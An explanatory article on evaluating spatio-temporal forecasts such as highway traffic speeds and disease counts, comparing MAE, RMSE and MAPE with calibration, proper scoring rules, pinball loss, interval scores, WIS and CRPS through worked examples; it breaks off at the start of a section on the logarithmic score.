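# MAE and RMSE versus probabilistic scores in spatio-temporal forecasting

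## Forecasts over places and times, and the ways to score them

A spatio-temporal forecast predicts one quantity at many places for several future time steps, such as traffic speed at each of 207 detectors on Los Angeles County highways over the next hour, or next week's disease cases in every province of a country. Much recent research uses spatio-temporal graph neural networks (STGNNs), which forecast each place from its own past and that of linked places. *A Systematic Literature Review of Spatio-Temporal Graph Neural Network Models* (Corradini, Gerosa and colleagues, 2024) found 17 papers on STGNNs in leading journals and conferences for 2020, and 139 for 2024.

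Researchers usually compare these models by mean absolute error (MAE) and root mean squared error (RMSE), which both measure how far single predicted values fall from what happened. Neither measures the forecast's uncertainty, which many models don't output at all. People who act on forecasts often need this information. For example, a health authority planning hospital beds wants to know how bad a wave could plausibly get, as well as its most likely size. *Beyond Point Forecasts* (Besher, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) describes similar needs in power supply, flood assessment, finance and transport.

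The question is whether a ranking of models by MAE and RMSE still holds when the scoring includes uncertainty, and what the usual results table leaves out where it does not. The evidence comes from the mathematics of the scores, counts of what published papers report, experiments that score the same models both ways, and the practice of weather, epidemic and electricity forecasters who already issue probabilities.

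### Sensors, time steps and links

The data form a table with T rows, one for each time step, and N columns, one for each place. Researchers call each place a sensor or a node, even if it has no instrument, so a province that reports case counts is also a sensor. METR-LA, which records traffic speeds in Los Angeles every five minutes from March to June 2012, has 207 columns and 34,272 rows. PEMS-BAY, from the San Francisco Bay Area in 2017, has 325 columns and 52,116 rows. Martin, Heilig and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Audit of Spatiotemporal Forecasting Benchmark Datasets and Models*, count both among the field's de facto standard benchmarks.

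Alongside the table comes a graph: a list of which sensors influence which, usually stored as an N-by-N matrix of weights. Li, Yu and colleagues (2017), in *Diffusion Convolutional Recurrent Neural Network*, whose set-up later traffic papers widely reuse, computed the weight between sensors i and j from the distance *d* between them along the road:

$$W_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{d_{ij}^2}{\sigma^2}\right) \text{ if } d_{ij} \le \kappa, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

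Sensors close together on the road get a weight near 1, and the constant σ sets how quickly the weight fades with distance. Sensors farther apart than the cut-off κ are not linked. Straight-line distance would be misleading because two detectors on opposite sides of a highway can be almost side by side and record very different speeds. Other graphs link sensors whose past readings are similar, and some models learn the links during training. Weather data often sit on a regular grid, where position alone determines each cell's neighbours.

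Traffic and travel are the most common subjects. Of the 366 papers that Corradini and colleagues reviewed, 102 concern mobility, 43 the environment, 33 energy and 23 health. Mobility includes travel demand as well as road speeds, and *UniST-Pred* (2026) tests one model on both highway speeds and New York taxi data. Environmental datasets contain readings from monitoring stations, such as wind speed or air pollution. Disease datasets tend to be much smaller. Martin and colleagues examine one with weekly chickenpox cases for 20 places over 522 weeks, and Besher and colleagues use daily COVID-19 cases in 11 Belgian provinces over 776 days.

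In the usual traffic task, the model receives the last 12 time steps and forecasts the next 12. With five-minute steps, that is one hour of input and one hour of output. The horizon is how far ahead a forecast looks, so horizon 3 is 15 minutes and horizon 12 is 60 minutes. Researchers cut the record into overlapping two-hour windows, each starting one step after the last, as *Weaver* (2025) describes. METR-LA yields 34,249 windows. For each of the two speed datasets, researchers typically train on the earliest 70% of the data, choose settings on the next 10%, and test on the final 20%. Outside traffic forecasting, the chickenpox task uses four weeks of data to forecast one week, and the Belgian task uses 60 days to forecast 30.

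### What a forecast can look like

A detector measures speeds on a road where traffic normally flows at about 55 miles per hour but occasionally jams. A forecast of the speed it will record an hour from now could take any of the forms below (the figures are invented).

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Point forecast | 54 mph |
| Quantiles | 5% chance of a speed below 31 mph, 50% below 54, 95% below 62 |
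| Prediction interval | 90% chance of a speed between 31 and 62 mph |
| Ensemble | 100 simulated speeds: 55, 58, 33, 51, 60 and so on |
| Predictive distribution | a probability for every range of speeds, such as 12% for anything below 40 mph |

The other forms of forecast can be derived from the full predictive distribution, but not the reverse. The figure of 54 mph, for example, fits both a road that never jams and one that jams every third evening. *Graph Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* (Cini, Marisca and colleagues, 2023), a tutorial on STGNNs, starts from the general task of approximating the probability distribution of future readings, then narrows to point forecasts.

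Forecasters who report a single number must choose which summary of the predicted distribution to give. The hubverse documentation page *Model output* sets out a file format for forecasting hubs, which collect predictions of the same quantity from many teams. Its worked example for a weekly disease rate has a mean of 5 and a median of 3. Either would be a defensible point forecast, but neither shows the one-in-four chance of a rate above 10. Hubs can ask for several forms of forecast at once. The hubverse example dataset *forecast data* contains predictions of weekly influenza hospital admissions as means, medians, quantiles and samples.

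These quantiles and intervals describe a marginal distribution, which is the distribution for one place at one time. An ensemble can represent the joint distribution over all places and times if each simulated future covers the whole network, so that a jam at one detector appears together with the queue at the next.

### From millions of errors to one table entry

Let *y* be the recorded value for test window *w*, sensor *i* and horizon *h*, let *ŷ* be the point forecast of it, and let *n* be the number of such pairs. The three usual measures are

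$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{w,i,h} \left|y_{w,i,h} - \hat{y}_{w,i,h}\right|$$

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{w,i,h} \left(y_{w,i,h} - \hat{y}_{w,i,h}\right)^2}$$

$$\text{MAPE} = \frac{100\%}{n}\sum_{w,i,h} \left|\frac{y_{w,i,h} - \hat{y}_{w,i,h}}{y_{w,i,h}}\right|$$

where MAPE stands for mean absolute percentage error. *UniST-Pred* calls reporting these three "standard practice".

MAE and RMSE both come out in the units of the data, but squaring gives large errors more weight. Suppose one model misses four readings by 2 mph each, while another gets three exactly right and misses the fourth by 6. The first has an MAE of 2 and an RMSE of 2; the second has an MAE of 1.5 and an RMSE of 3. Each model wins on one measure. (The two also favour different point forecasts, the median for MAE and the mean for RMSE.)

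MAPE divides each error by the recorded value, so a miss of 5 mph counts as 10% at 50 mph and as 50% at 10 mph. It is undefined when the recorded value is zero. Traffic researchers seldom run into this problem because zeros in their datasets commonly mark missing readings, which they exclude from the calculation, as *GAS-PFN* (2026) does. Excluding zeros would also remove a real standstill if a detector recorded one as zero. In disease data, weeks with no cases are real and frequent, so excluding them would distort the score.

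*Federated Learning with Graph-Based Aggregation for Traffic Forecasting* (2025) lists 6,850 test windows for METR-LA. With 207 sensors and 12 horizons, a single MAE averages about 17 million errors, before missing readings are removed. Because the windows overlap, these errors amount to far fewer than 17 million independent pieces of evidence. Nearly all of them come from about 1.4 million readings over 24 days, and the model forecast each reading twelve times, from an hour to five minutes ahead.

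Many papers give separate figures for three horizons. These are the results that Li and colleagues reported for their own network, DCRNN, on METR-LA:

| Horizon | MAE (mph) | RMSE (mph) | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 2.77 | 5.38 | 7.3% |
| 30 minutes | 3.15 | 6.45 | 8.8% |
| 60 minutes | 3.60 | 7.59 | 10.5% |

A forecast built only from averages of past seasons had an MAE of 4.16 mph at all three horizons, so the network improved on it by about half a mile per hour at 60 minutes. At that horizon, the network's RMSE is more than twice its MAE. The ratio would be about 1.25 if the errors followed one bell curve centred on zero, with the same spread at every sensor and hour. Most forecasts must therefore be close while a minority miss badly. The table cannot show where and when the large errors happen, or whether a model could have flagged those moments as uncertain in advance.

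Papers average errors over horizons in different ways, and their labels do not always make the method clear. Martin and colleagues average over all 12 horizons and list 3.03 for DCRNN on METR-LA. *SIMBAD* (2026) reports both averages over all horizons and figures for single horizons. *GAS-PFN* reports cumulative errors, so its 60-minute figure pools every step up to the hour, whereas the 60-minute row above covers only the twelfth step. Since errors grow with the horizon, a pooled figure will normally look better than a single-step figure for the same model.

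Cini and colleagues point out that the best model can change with the measure. For example, *ST-GFM* (2026) reports a 60-minute MAE of 1.576 mph on PEMS-BAY, down from 2.07 for DCRNN in 2017. That is the lowest MAE of the thirteen methods compared, 3.3% below the next best, T-Graphormer. But T-Graphormer has the lowest RMSE at every horizon on the same dataset, even though both measures score only point forecasts.

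### Calibration and sharpness

A forecaster's 90% intervals should contain the outcome nine times in ten. If only 700 of 1,000 do, the forecaster is overconfident; if 990 do, the intervals are wider than they need to be. The share of outcomes that fall inside the intervals is called coverage. *Verifying probabilistic forecasts* (Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, 2004) defines a method as calibrated if events to which it gives probability *p* occur with relative frequency *p*.

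A forecast can be well calibrated without being useful. A forecaster could take the range that held 90% of past speeds on a road and issue it every five minutes for a year. As long as traffic patterns stayed the same, about 90% of readings would fall inside that range, but the forecast would not help anyone make a decision about a particular evening. It lacks sharpness, which is how narrow the predictive distributions are.

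Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, illustrated the difference with a simulation. Each round starts with a number μ, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, which represents the current state of the weather. The outcome then comes from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. An ideal forecaster knows μ and issues exactly that distribution. A "climatological" forecaster ignores μ and always issues a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2, which is the long-run distribution of the outcomes. Over 10,000 rounds, both passed a standard check of calibration, but the ideal forecaster's 90% intervals were about 3.3 units wide and the climatological forecaster's were about 4.7.

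Gneiting and colleagues concluded from this that a forecaster should make the distributions as sharp as possible subject to calibration. Calibration comes first because anyone can narrow an interval by ignoring risks. A point forecast, treated as an interval, has zero width, so it is perfectly sharp but almost never contains the outcome. Scores such as the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) measure calibration and sharpness together in one number.

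Coverage is also an average, so it can mislead in the same way as MAE. If intervals contain 98% of outcomes in quiet hours and 66% in rush hours, and rush hours make up a quarter of the day, overall coverage is exactly 90%. The forecast passes the overall check even though its intervals are unreliable when most people are on the road.

Prediction intervals have to account for two kinds of uncertainty. The first comes from chance events in the world. No model can predict at 4:40 p.m. that two cars will collide at 5:30. The second comes from training the model on only a few months of data, since a different few months would have produced a slightly different model. More data reduces only the second kind.

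*ST-GFM* reports an MAE of 1.576 ± 0.006 mph, where the ±0.006 reflects how much the average error varied between training runs. This margin helps a reader judge whether the lead over T-Graphormer is luck, but such margins in results tables are easy to mistake for forecast uncertainty. An average over millions of errors can be stable to the second decimal while single forecasts miss by 20 mph, so a traffic controller who wants to know how far off tonight's forecast for one junction could be needs a different number.

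## Theory: what MAE and RMSE reward

Suppose traffic on a stretch of road at 5:30 p.m. moves at 60 mph with probability 0.7 and is jammed, moving at 20 mph, with probability 0.3. Two forecasters know these probabilities, but each can publish only one number. One publishes the median, 60, and the other publishes the mean, which is 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 20 = 48.

Over many evenings, the first forecaster is exactly right 70% of the time and misses by 40 mph otherwise. That gives an MAE of 0.3 × 40 = 12 mph and an RMSE of √(0.3 × 40²) = 21.9 mph. The second misses by 12 mph when traffic flows and by 28 mph when it jams, for an MAE of 16.8 and an RMSE of 18.3. So the first wins on MAE and the second on RMSE, although both know the same thing about the road. The winner on RMSE also forecasts a speed that never occurs. (Weather models trained on squared error produce blurred maps for the same reason.)

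MAPE, the third measure in the usual results table, favours yet another number:

| Forecast | MAE (mph) | RMSE (mph) | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (the median) | 12.0 | 21.9 | 60.0% |
| 48 (the mean) | 16.8 | 18.3 | 56.0% |
| 20 (the jam speed) | 28.0 | 33.5 | 46.7% |

MAPE divides each error by the recorded speed, so an error of a given size counts most in a jam, when speeds are low. Someone who forecasts a jam every evening therefore gets the best MAPE, despite being wrong seven times in ten. Gneiting (2010) warns in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* that MAPE tends to favour severe underforecasts.

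### Why the mean and why the median

Let *Y* be the future speed, μ its mean and *x* the point forecast. Write the error *Y* − *x* as (*Y* − μ) + (μ − *x*) and square it. The cross term averages to zero, because *Y* − μ does, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(Y-x)^2\right] = \text{Var}(Y) + (\mu - x)^2.$$

The forecaster cannot control the variance. The second term is zero when *x* equals the mean and positive everywhere else, so the mean minimises expected squared error and therefore the RMSE. On the example road, the variance is 336. A forecast of 60 adds 12² = 144, giving an expected squared error of 480 and an RMSE of 21.9.

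For absolute error, consider what happens when the forecaster raises *x* by a small amount δ. The error grows by δ whenever the outcome is at or below *x*, and shrinks by δ whenever it is above. The expected change is

$$\delta\,\left[P(Y \le x) - P(Y > x)\right],$$

which is negative as long as less than half the probability lies at or below the forecast. It therefore pays to keep raising the forecast until it reaches the median. Going from 48 to 49 mph on the example road makes the error 1 mph larger on 30% of evenings and 1 mph smaller on 70%, a net gain of 0.4. Twelve such steps lead to 60 and account for the whole difference between 16.8 and 12.

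This calculation depends on how much probability lies on each side of the forecast, not on how far away the outcomes are. If jammed traffic moved at 5 mph instead of 20, the median would still be 60, but the mean would drop from 48 to 43.5.

The median can also be unstable. When the risk of a jam is exactly one half, every speed from 20 to 60 mph is a median and has the same expected absolute error. Taggart (2022) notes in *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* that this can happen with two-peaked distributions. If the estimated risk rises from 49% to 51%, the median drops by 40 mph and the mean by less than 1 mph.

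### A 5% risk and a 30% risk

Suppose one model estimates the risk of a jam on the road at 5% and another at 30%. The median is 60 in both cases, so if both models report it, their forecasts are the same every evening, and their MAE and RMSE are identical over any test period, whichever model is right. The difference in risk would matter a great deal to a traffic controller deciding whether to keep a recovery truck on standby.

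If both report the mean instead, their forecasts are 58 and 48. If jams actually happen on 30% of evenings, the first model will have an RMSE of about 20.9 and the second 18.3, so the model with the better estimate of the risk scores better. But readers still can't tell the risk of a jam from the number 48 alone. The next section explains scores for whole distributions, which take that risk into account.

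The problem remains when the distribution is symmetric. The mean and median are then equal, so the same forecast is best under both MAE and RMSE. But a model that predicts speeds within 2 mph of 55 and one that predicts speeds within 15 mph of 55 would both give 55 as their point forecast.

### Consistent scores and elicitable targets

Gneiting generalises these results. A scoring function S(*x*, *y*) gives a penalty for the forecast *x* when the outcome is *y*. Let T be the summary that someone wants from the forecaster, such as the mean. The scoring function is consistent for T if, for every distribution F the forecaster might believe, every value *t* of T under F, and every alternative forecast *x*,

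$$\mathbb{E}_F\left[S(t,Y)\right] \le \mathbb{E}_F\left[S(x,Y)\right].$$

A scoring function is consistent for a summary if forecasters cannot expect a better score by reporting anything other than that summary. It is strictly consistent if every other answer has a worse expected score. A summary is elicitable if at least one strictly consistent scoring function exists for it. The mean is elicitable through squared error and the median through absolute error. Other quantiles are elicitable too.

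The variance, the most familiar measure of spread, is not elicitable. If two distributions have the same value of an elicitable summary, any mixture of them must have that value too. A road that certainly runs at 60 has a variance of zero, and so does a road that certainly runs at 20, but the 70/30 mixture has a variance of 336. So no scoring function can make the true variance the best answer when the forecaster reports only the variance. Gneiting proved that conditional value-at-risk, a popular risk measure in finance that averages the worst few percent of outcomes, is not elicitable either. Brehmer, Gneiting and colleagues (2021) show in *Using scoring functions to evaluate point process forecasts* that the mean and variance are elicitable as a pair, but researchers can't fix a point-only table by adding one column for a stated spread and scoring it alone.

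To show how badly a mismatch can mislead, Gneiting simulated a volatile daily asset price. Each day's value is the square of a normally distributed number with mean zero and variance σ², which changes daily in response to recent values. Three hypothetical forecasters each predict the price 100,000 times. A statistician knows the process and the current σ², and predicts the true mean, σ². An optimist always predicts 5, and a pessimist always predicts 0.05.

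The pessimist had an MAE of 0.96, the statistician 0.97 and the optimist 4.35. The pessimist, who ignored the data and always forecast the same tiny number, narrowly beat the statistician, who had all the available information. This happened because the statistician reported the mean, while the median minimizes expected absolute error. The two are far apart here because squared normal values are heavily skewed. Most are small and a few are very large, so the median is only 0.455 times the mean. A fourth forecaster, who had the same information as the statistician but reported the median, had an MAE of 0.86. On squared error, the statistician scored 5.07, well ahead of the pessimist's 7.61.

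Even with the correct target, perfect knowledge of the process lowered the MAE by only about 10% compared with a constant forecast of 0.05. Two forecasters can therefore have similar MAEs even when one has far more information about the process than the other.

### Data that are mostly zeros

Skewed distributions of this kind are common when the forecast is a count. In *Uncertainty Quantification of Sparse Travel Demand Prediction with Spatial-Temporal Graph Neural Networks*, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2022) forecast for-hire vehicle trips between 67 zones of Manhattan, which form 4,489 origin-destination pairs. Half of the entries are zero with hourly time steps, 70% with 15-minute steps and 88% with five-minute steps. Unlike the zeros in highway speed data, these are real observations of intervals in which nobody made the trip.

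If each pair has a 12% chance of exactly one trip in the next five minutes and otherwise has none, forecasting zero everywhere gives an MAE of 0.12, while forecasting the mean of 0.12 trips gives 0.21. The all-zero forecast has the lowest expected MAE as long as no pair has more than a 50% chance of a trip. But it predicts no trips anywhere in Manhattan, when about 540 are expected. The mean forecast has a slightly lower RMSE, 0.325 compared with 0.346 for the all-zero forecast.

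Real pairs differ, and the busiest have medians above zero, but the five-minute results still fit this pattern. A historical average had an MAE of 0.149 trips, better than the 0.159 of STGCN, a graph network that outputs point forecasts. Zhuang and colleagues rounded both forecasts to whole trips, so the historical average became zero wherever it was below one half.

The same experiment also provides a check on the theory, because it reports two MAEs for each model that outputs a distribution, one for the distribution's mean and one for its median. If the distributions were right, the median would always have the lower MAE, apart from chance. It did in all five data settings with a negative binomial distribution, a standard choice for counts. But with a version that adds extra probability at zero, the mean had the lower MAE in four of the five. *Uncertainty Quantification via Spatial-Temporal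 Tweedie Model* (Jiang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up on the same data, used another distribution suited to many zeros, and the mean had the lower MAE in all five settings, for example 0.139 against 0.147 at five minutes. Chance is an unlikely explanation with test sets this large. The predicted medians were probably not the true ones, which would mean that the distributions had the wrong shape even where their MAE was the lowest in the table.

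Medians are also a problem when forecasts are added up over places, because the sum of the medians is generally not the median of the total. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) gives an example with two skewed series that each have a mean of 2 and a median of 1.678. The means add up to 4, which is the mean of the total. The medians add up to 3.356, but the median of the total is 3.672 if the series are independent, 3.420 if they tend to rise together, and 3.828 if one tends to rise when the other falls. A fleet operator who needs a city total should therefore ask for mean forecasts and judge them by squared error.

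### Training on one error and ranking by the other

The training loss determines which summary a neural network outputs. Its forecasts approach medians when it is trained on absolute error and means when it is trained on squared error. If researchers train a network on absolute error and then rank it by RMSE, the expected squared error of every forecast includes an extra (mean − median)², by the formula above, even if the network predicts the medians exactly.

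This penalty is limited because the mean and median of a distribution never differ by more than one standard deviation. Reporting the true median can therefore at most double the expected squared error, which raises the RMSE by 41%. On the example road it raises the RMSE by 20%. Leads on traffic benchmarks are often much smaller. ST-GFM's lead in MAE on PEMS-BAY was 3.3%, while T-Graphormer had the lower RMSE. Perhaps ST-GFM's forecasts lie closer to the medians and T-Graphormer's closer to the means, or perhaps T-Graphormer handles jams better, but we can't tell which from MAE and RMSE alone.

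In *Beyond Model Ranking*, Nie, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how the training loss affects forecasts of 31,213 series of daily retail sales, changing only the loss for each model. On series with many zero-sales days, XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, under-forecast sales by about 39% when trained on absolute error and over-forecast them by about 12% when trained on squared error.

Over all series, each of the two XGBoost versions did better on the measure it was trained on. Training on absolute error gave an absolute error of 42.7% of total sales, against 46.8% for training on squared error, while the squared errors were 12.1 and 11.9 respectively. In the same test, a neural network called TFT did better on both measures when trained on absolute error. Squared error lets a few huge sales days dominate training, which may have made the network harder to fit. Theory identifies the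 best forecast for each score, but a model trained on that score will not necessarily come closest to that forecast.

The choice between MAE and RMSE affects some model rankings more than others. *QuitoBench* (2026), a forecasting benchmark, ranked the same models by MAE and by mean squared error in 18 test configurations. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, ranged from 0.685 to 0.952 and averaged 0.847. CrossFormer came first overall on both measures. *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* (2022), a large comparison of error measures, found only small differences between the rankings those measures produce.

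The choice between MAE and RMSE can change the order of methods with similar scores. In *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, Islam and Mohammed (2026) forecast monthly spending by 1,887 business customers and scored each method on scaled versions of MAE and RMSE. IMAPA, a method for irregular demand, beat the neural model Chronos-2 on scaled RMSE (0.838 against 0.852) but did worse on scaled MAE (0.975 against 0.947). On a public dataset of Walmart sales, the ranking was the same under both measures.

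Agreement between MAE and RMSE is to be expected, because a model with better information about tomorrow's traffic will usually predict both the mean and the median better, and on a quiet road the two are almost equal. The choice of measure matters most for skewed or two-peaked outcomes and for models that are nearly tied. Agreement also doesn't show that a model estimates the risks well, since both measures score only the point forecast.

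### When the two errors are the right measures

MAE is a sound way to compare forecasters if the client asks for the median, as is RMSE if the client asks for the mean. Gneiting objects to asking for "some" forecast and then applying "some" score. The client should either announce the scoring function in advance, so that forecasters can work out the best forecast under it, or request a specific summary, such as the median or mean, and use a score that is consistent for it.

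The purpose of the forecast should decide whether to predict the mean or the median. The mean suits quantities that people add up, such as trips or megawatt-hours, while the median suits a user whose loss is proportional to the size of the error and the same for overprediction and underprediction.

Taggart recounts that the Australian Bureau of Meteorology asked its forecasters for a single daily maximum temperature but had no policy on which summary that should be, so it had to choose one later. A team then wrote down two preferences that it thought the public would share. The first was that five errors of 1°C are better than four perfect forecasts and one error of 4°C. The second was that an error of 9°C followed by a perfect forecast is better than an error of 8°C followed by one of 4°C.

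MAE violates the first preference because it gives the five small errors a score of 1 and the alternative 0.8. Mean squared error violates the second because it gives the preferred option 40.5 and the alternative 40. The team chose Huber loss, which squares errors up to 3°C and grows linearly beyond that threshold. The best forecast under this loss is a compromise between the median and the mean.

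Reporting several measures is a common safeguard. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) reports four, on the grounds that rankings depend on the measure and that papers with only one seldom defend their choice. But if the measures have different targets, no single forecast can be best on all of them. Gneiting cites the U.S. Census Bureau, which planned to judge its population estimates by both RMSE and MAPE and so set its scientists an impossible task. His solution for forecasting competitions is to let participants submit a separate forecast for each measure. A model that outputs a full distribution can supply all of these forecasts, whereas the developers of a point-only model would have to retrain it for each measure.

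## Theory: how quantile, interval and distribution scores work

On the example road, where traffic flows at 60 mph or jams at 20, a model that put the risk of a jam at 5% and one that put it at 30% had the same MAE. To tell them apart, a score must use both the forecast probabilities and the speed that the detector then records. Such a function, called a scoring rule, assigns a number S(*F*, *y*) to a forecast distribution *F* and an outcome *y*. Sign conventions differ, but lower scores are better below unless stated otherwise.

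### Scores that reward honest probabilities

The simplest idea is to score forecasters by the probability they gave to whatever happened, but this rewards them for overstating their confidence. If the true risk of a jam is 30%, a forecaster who reports that risk scores 0.7 on the 70% of evenings without a jam and 0.3 on the rest, an average of 0.58. A forecaster who knows the risk but declares free flow certain scores 1 on the evenings without a jam and 0 on the rest, an average of 0.70.

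A proper scoring rule removes that incentive. If outcomes come from a distribution *G*, then for every other forecast *F*,

$$\mathbb{E}_G\left[S(G,Y)\right] \le \mathbb{E}_G\left[S(F,Y)\right].$$

The rule is strictly proper if *G* alone reaches the minimum. The standard treatment is Gneiting and Raftery's *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005), which the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* published in 2007.

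MAE and RMSE satisfy this rule. Gneiting points out that any score that is consistent for a summary, such as the median, becomes a proper scoring rule when applied to that summary of the forecast distribution. But the absolute error of the median is not strictly proper, because all forecast distributions with the same median get the same score.

Gneiting and Raftery show with real forecasts that an improper score can reward overconfidence. They took 16,015 two-day-ahead forecasts of sea-level pressure in the Pacific Northwest, each an ensemble of five simulations. The ensembles were overconfident, with the RMSE of their mean 1.55 times their typical spread. Gneiting and Raftery turned each ensemble into a normal distribution, multiplied its standard deviation by a factor *r*, and looked for the *r* with the best average score. Under four proper scores, the best *r* lay between 1.62 and 2.41.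 They also tried an intuitive but improper score, the probability that the forecast gave to pressures within 1 millibar of the recorded one. The best *r* was then 0.02, which shrinks an already overconfident forecast almost to a point.

Adding the stated variance to the squared error doesn't fix a table that scores only point forecasts, because the resulting score is also improper. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the mean and claiming zero variance.

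### Pinball loss and the bike station

Pinball loss scores a forecast *q* of a single quantile at level τ:

$$L_\tau(q,y) = \begin{cases} \tau\,(y-q) & \text{if } y \ge q \\ (1-\tau)\,(q-y) & \text{if } y < q. \end{cases}$$

For the 0.9 quantile, the pinball loss is 0.9 per unit of error when the forecast is too low and 0.1 per unit when it is too high. By the same argument as for the median, raising the forecast reduces the expected loss until a share τ of the probability lies at or below the forecast. At τ = 0.5 the two rates are equal, and the pinball loss is half the absolute error.

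Some decisions need this kind of forecast. Suppose a bike-share operator stocks a station each morning. A customer who finds no bike costs the operator 4, and a bike left over at the end of the day costs 1. Adding one more bike saves 4 if demand exceeds the current stock and wastes 1 if it doesn't, so the operator should keep adding bikes while the probability that the stock covers demand is below 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. The operator should therefore stock the 0.8 quantile of demand.

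If demand is normal with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 5, that quantile is about 24 bikes. Stocking 24 has an expected cost of 7.0 a day, compared with 10.0 for stocking the mean. At another station with the same mean but a standard deviation of 10, the right stock is about 28. An operator who has only the forecast "20" for each station can't know that the two stations need different stocks.

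The operator's daily cost is five times the pinball loss at level 0.8. Ranking demand models by that loss therefore ranks them by how much money the operator would lose, provided the operator stocks each model's 0.8 quantile. A different cost ratio requires a different quantile, which may change the ranking. Pinball loss at a single level is also limited because it doesn't depend on the rest of the distribution. On the example road, the 0.9 quantile is 60 mph whether the risk of a jam is 5% or 30%.

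### The interval score

A central 80% prediction interval runs from the 0.1 quantile to the 0.9 quantile. More generally, let α be the probability that the outcome falls outside the interval, so α is 0.2 here. For an interval from *l* to *u*, the interval score is

$$\text{IS}_\alpha = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\,(l-y)\,\mathbf{1}(y<l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\,(y-u)\,\mathbf{1}(y>u),$$

where **1**(·) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The forecaster pays the width of the interval every time, plus a penalty for each miss in proportion to its distance. For an 80% interval, each mile per hour outside costs 10; for a 98% interval, it costs 100.

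The correct 80% interval for the example road runs from 20 to 60 mph. It is 40 mph wide and always contains the observed speed, so it scores 40. A point forecast of 60 mph, treated as an interval of zero width, misses by 40 mph on 30% of evenings and scores 10 × 0.3 × 40 = 120. The model that predicts a 5% jam risk also scores 120, because its 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles are both 60 mph.

But a model that put the risk of a jam at 15% would give the range 20 to 60 and score 40, the same as the model with the correct 30%. Scoring a single interval can therefore detect a large error in the jam risk but miss a smaller one.

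Scores at different levels are also not comparable. *Convolution of Scale Invariant Continuous Ranked Probability Scores* (2023) gives the example of an outcome that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The correct 90% interval has an expected score of 0.95, the correct 80% interval 0.90 and the correct 2% interval 0.51, although all three come from the same true distribution. Forecasters who could choose their own level would pick a low one, so whoever runs the comparison has to fix the level in advance.

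The interval score is the sum of the pinball losses at the two ends, multiplied by 2/α. On the road, the expected pinball loss is 2.8 for the correct 0.1 quantile and 1.2 for the correct 0.9 quantile, so the expected interval score is (2.8 + 1.2) × 10 = 40. Some papers, including *When Stress Tests Miss the Risk* (2026), leave out the multiplier, which would give 4 for the same interval. Others include a factor of 2 in the pinball loss. These constants don't affect the ranking within a table, but scores from papers that use different constants aren't comparable.

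### From a few quantiles to the whole distribution

Combining several intervals gives a fuller check. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, describe the weighted interval score (WIS), which epidemic forecasters use widely. For a median *m* and *K* intervals,

$$\text{WIS} = \frac{1}{K+\frac12}\left(\frac12\,|y-m| + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,\text{IS}_{\alpha_k}\right).$$

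With these weights, the WIS is twice the average pinball loss over the 2*K* + 1 quantiles. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) points out that training a model on pinball loss at these levels therefore amounts to training it on the WIS. The score also splits into the average width of the intervals and separate penalties for forecasting too high and too low, so a reader can see why one model beat another.

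As the quantiles become more numerous and evenly spaced, the WIS approaches the continuous ranked probability score:

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y) = 2\int_0^1 L_\tau\left(F^{-1}(\tau),y\right)d\tau = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\left(F(x)-\mathbf{1}(x\ge y)\right)^2dx.$$

In the first expression, *F*⁻¹(τ) is the forecast's τ quantile, so the average pinball loss over all quantiles is half the CRPS. Each quantile suits a user with a particular ratio of costs, as at the bike station, so the CRPS amounts to an average of the loss over users with every possible ratio.

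The second expression compares probabilities instead. *F*(*x*) is the forecast probability that the speed will be *x* or lower, and the outcome is 1 if it was and 0 if it wasn't. The CRPS squares the difference between the two at each speed *x* and adds up the squares over all speeds.

On the road, suppose a model puts the risk of a jam at *p*. For every speed between 20 and 60, *F*(*x*) is then *p*. The score is 40(1 − *p*)² if traffic jams and 40*p*² if it flows, and with a true risk of 0.3 the average is

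$$\mathbb{E}\left[\text{CRPS}\right] = 8.4 + 40\,(p-0.3)^2.$$

Forecasting the true risk scores 8.4, which no forecaster can beat because it reflects the uncertainty of the road itself. The 5% model scores 10.9, and the point forecast of 60, which sets the risk to zero, scores 12. Since even the best forecast scores well above zero, a CRPS means little without another forecast of the same data for comparison.

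That 12 is also the MAE of the point forecast. A point forecast puts all the probability on one value, so the gap between *F*(*x*) and the result is 1 between the forecast and the outcome and 0 elsewhere. The CRPS is therefore the distance between the forecast and the outcome. The WIS also reduces to the absolute error, so researchers can put point-only and probabilistic models in one table, as *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* does.

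For an ensemble, a third form is convenient:

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y) = \mathbb{E}\,|X-y| - \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,|X-X'|,$$

where *X* and *X′* are two independent draws from the forecast. The first term is the average distance between the simulated speeds and the recorded one. The second is half the average distance between two simulated speeds. Without it, the best ensemble would have every member equal to the median.

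A WIS computed from a limited set of quantiles only approximates the CRPS. Bracher and colleagues discuss a common set of 23 quantiles, which are closer together near the extremes than in the middle. With this set, the correct forecast for the road has an expected WIS of 7.4, while its expected CRPS is 8.4. Two WIS values are comparable only if both use the same quantile levels.

### The logarithmic score

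The log score is the negative logarithm of the probability, or probability density, that the forecast gave to the outcome:

$$\text{LogS}(F,y) = -\log f(y).$$

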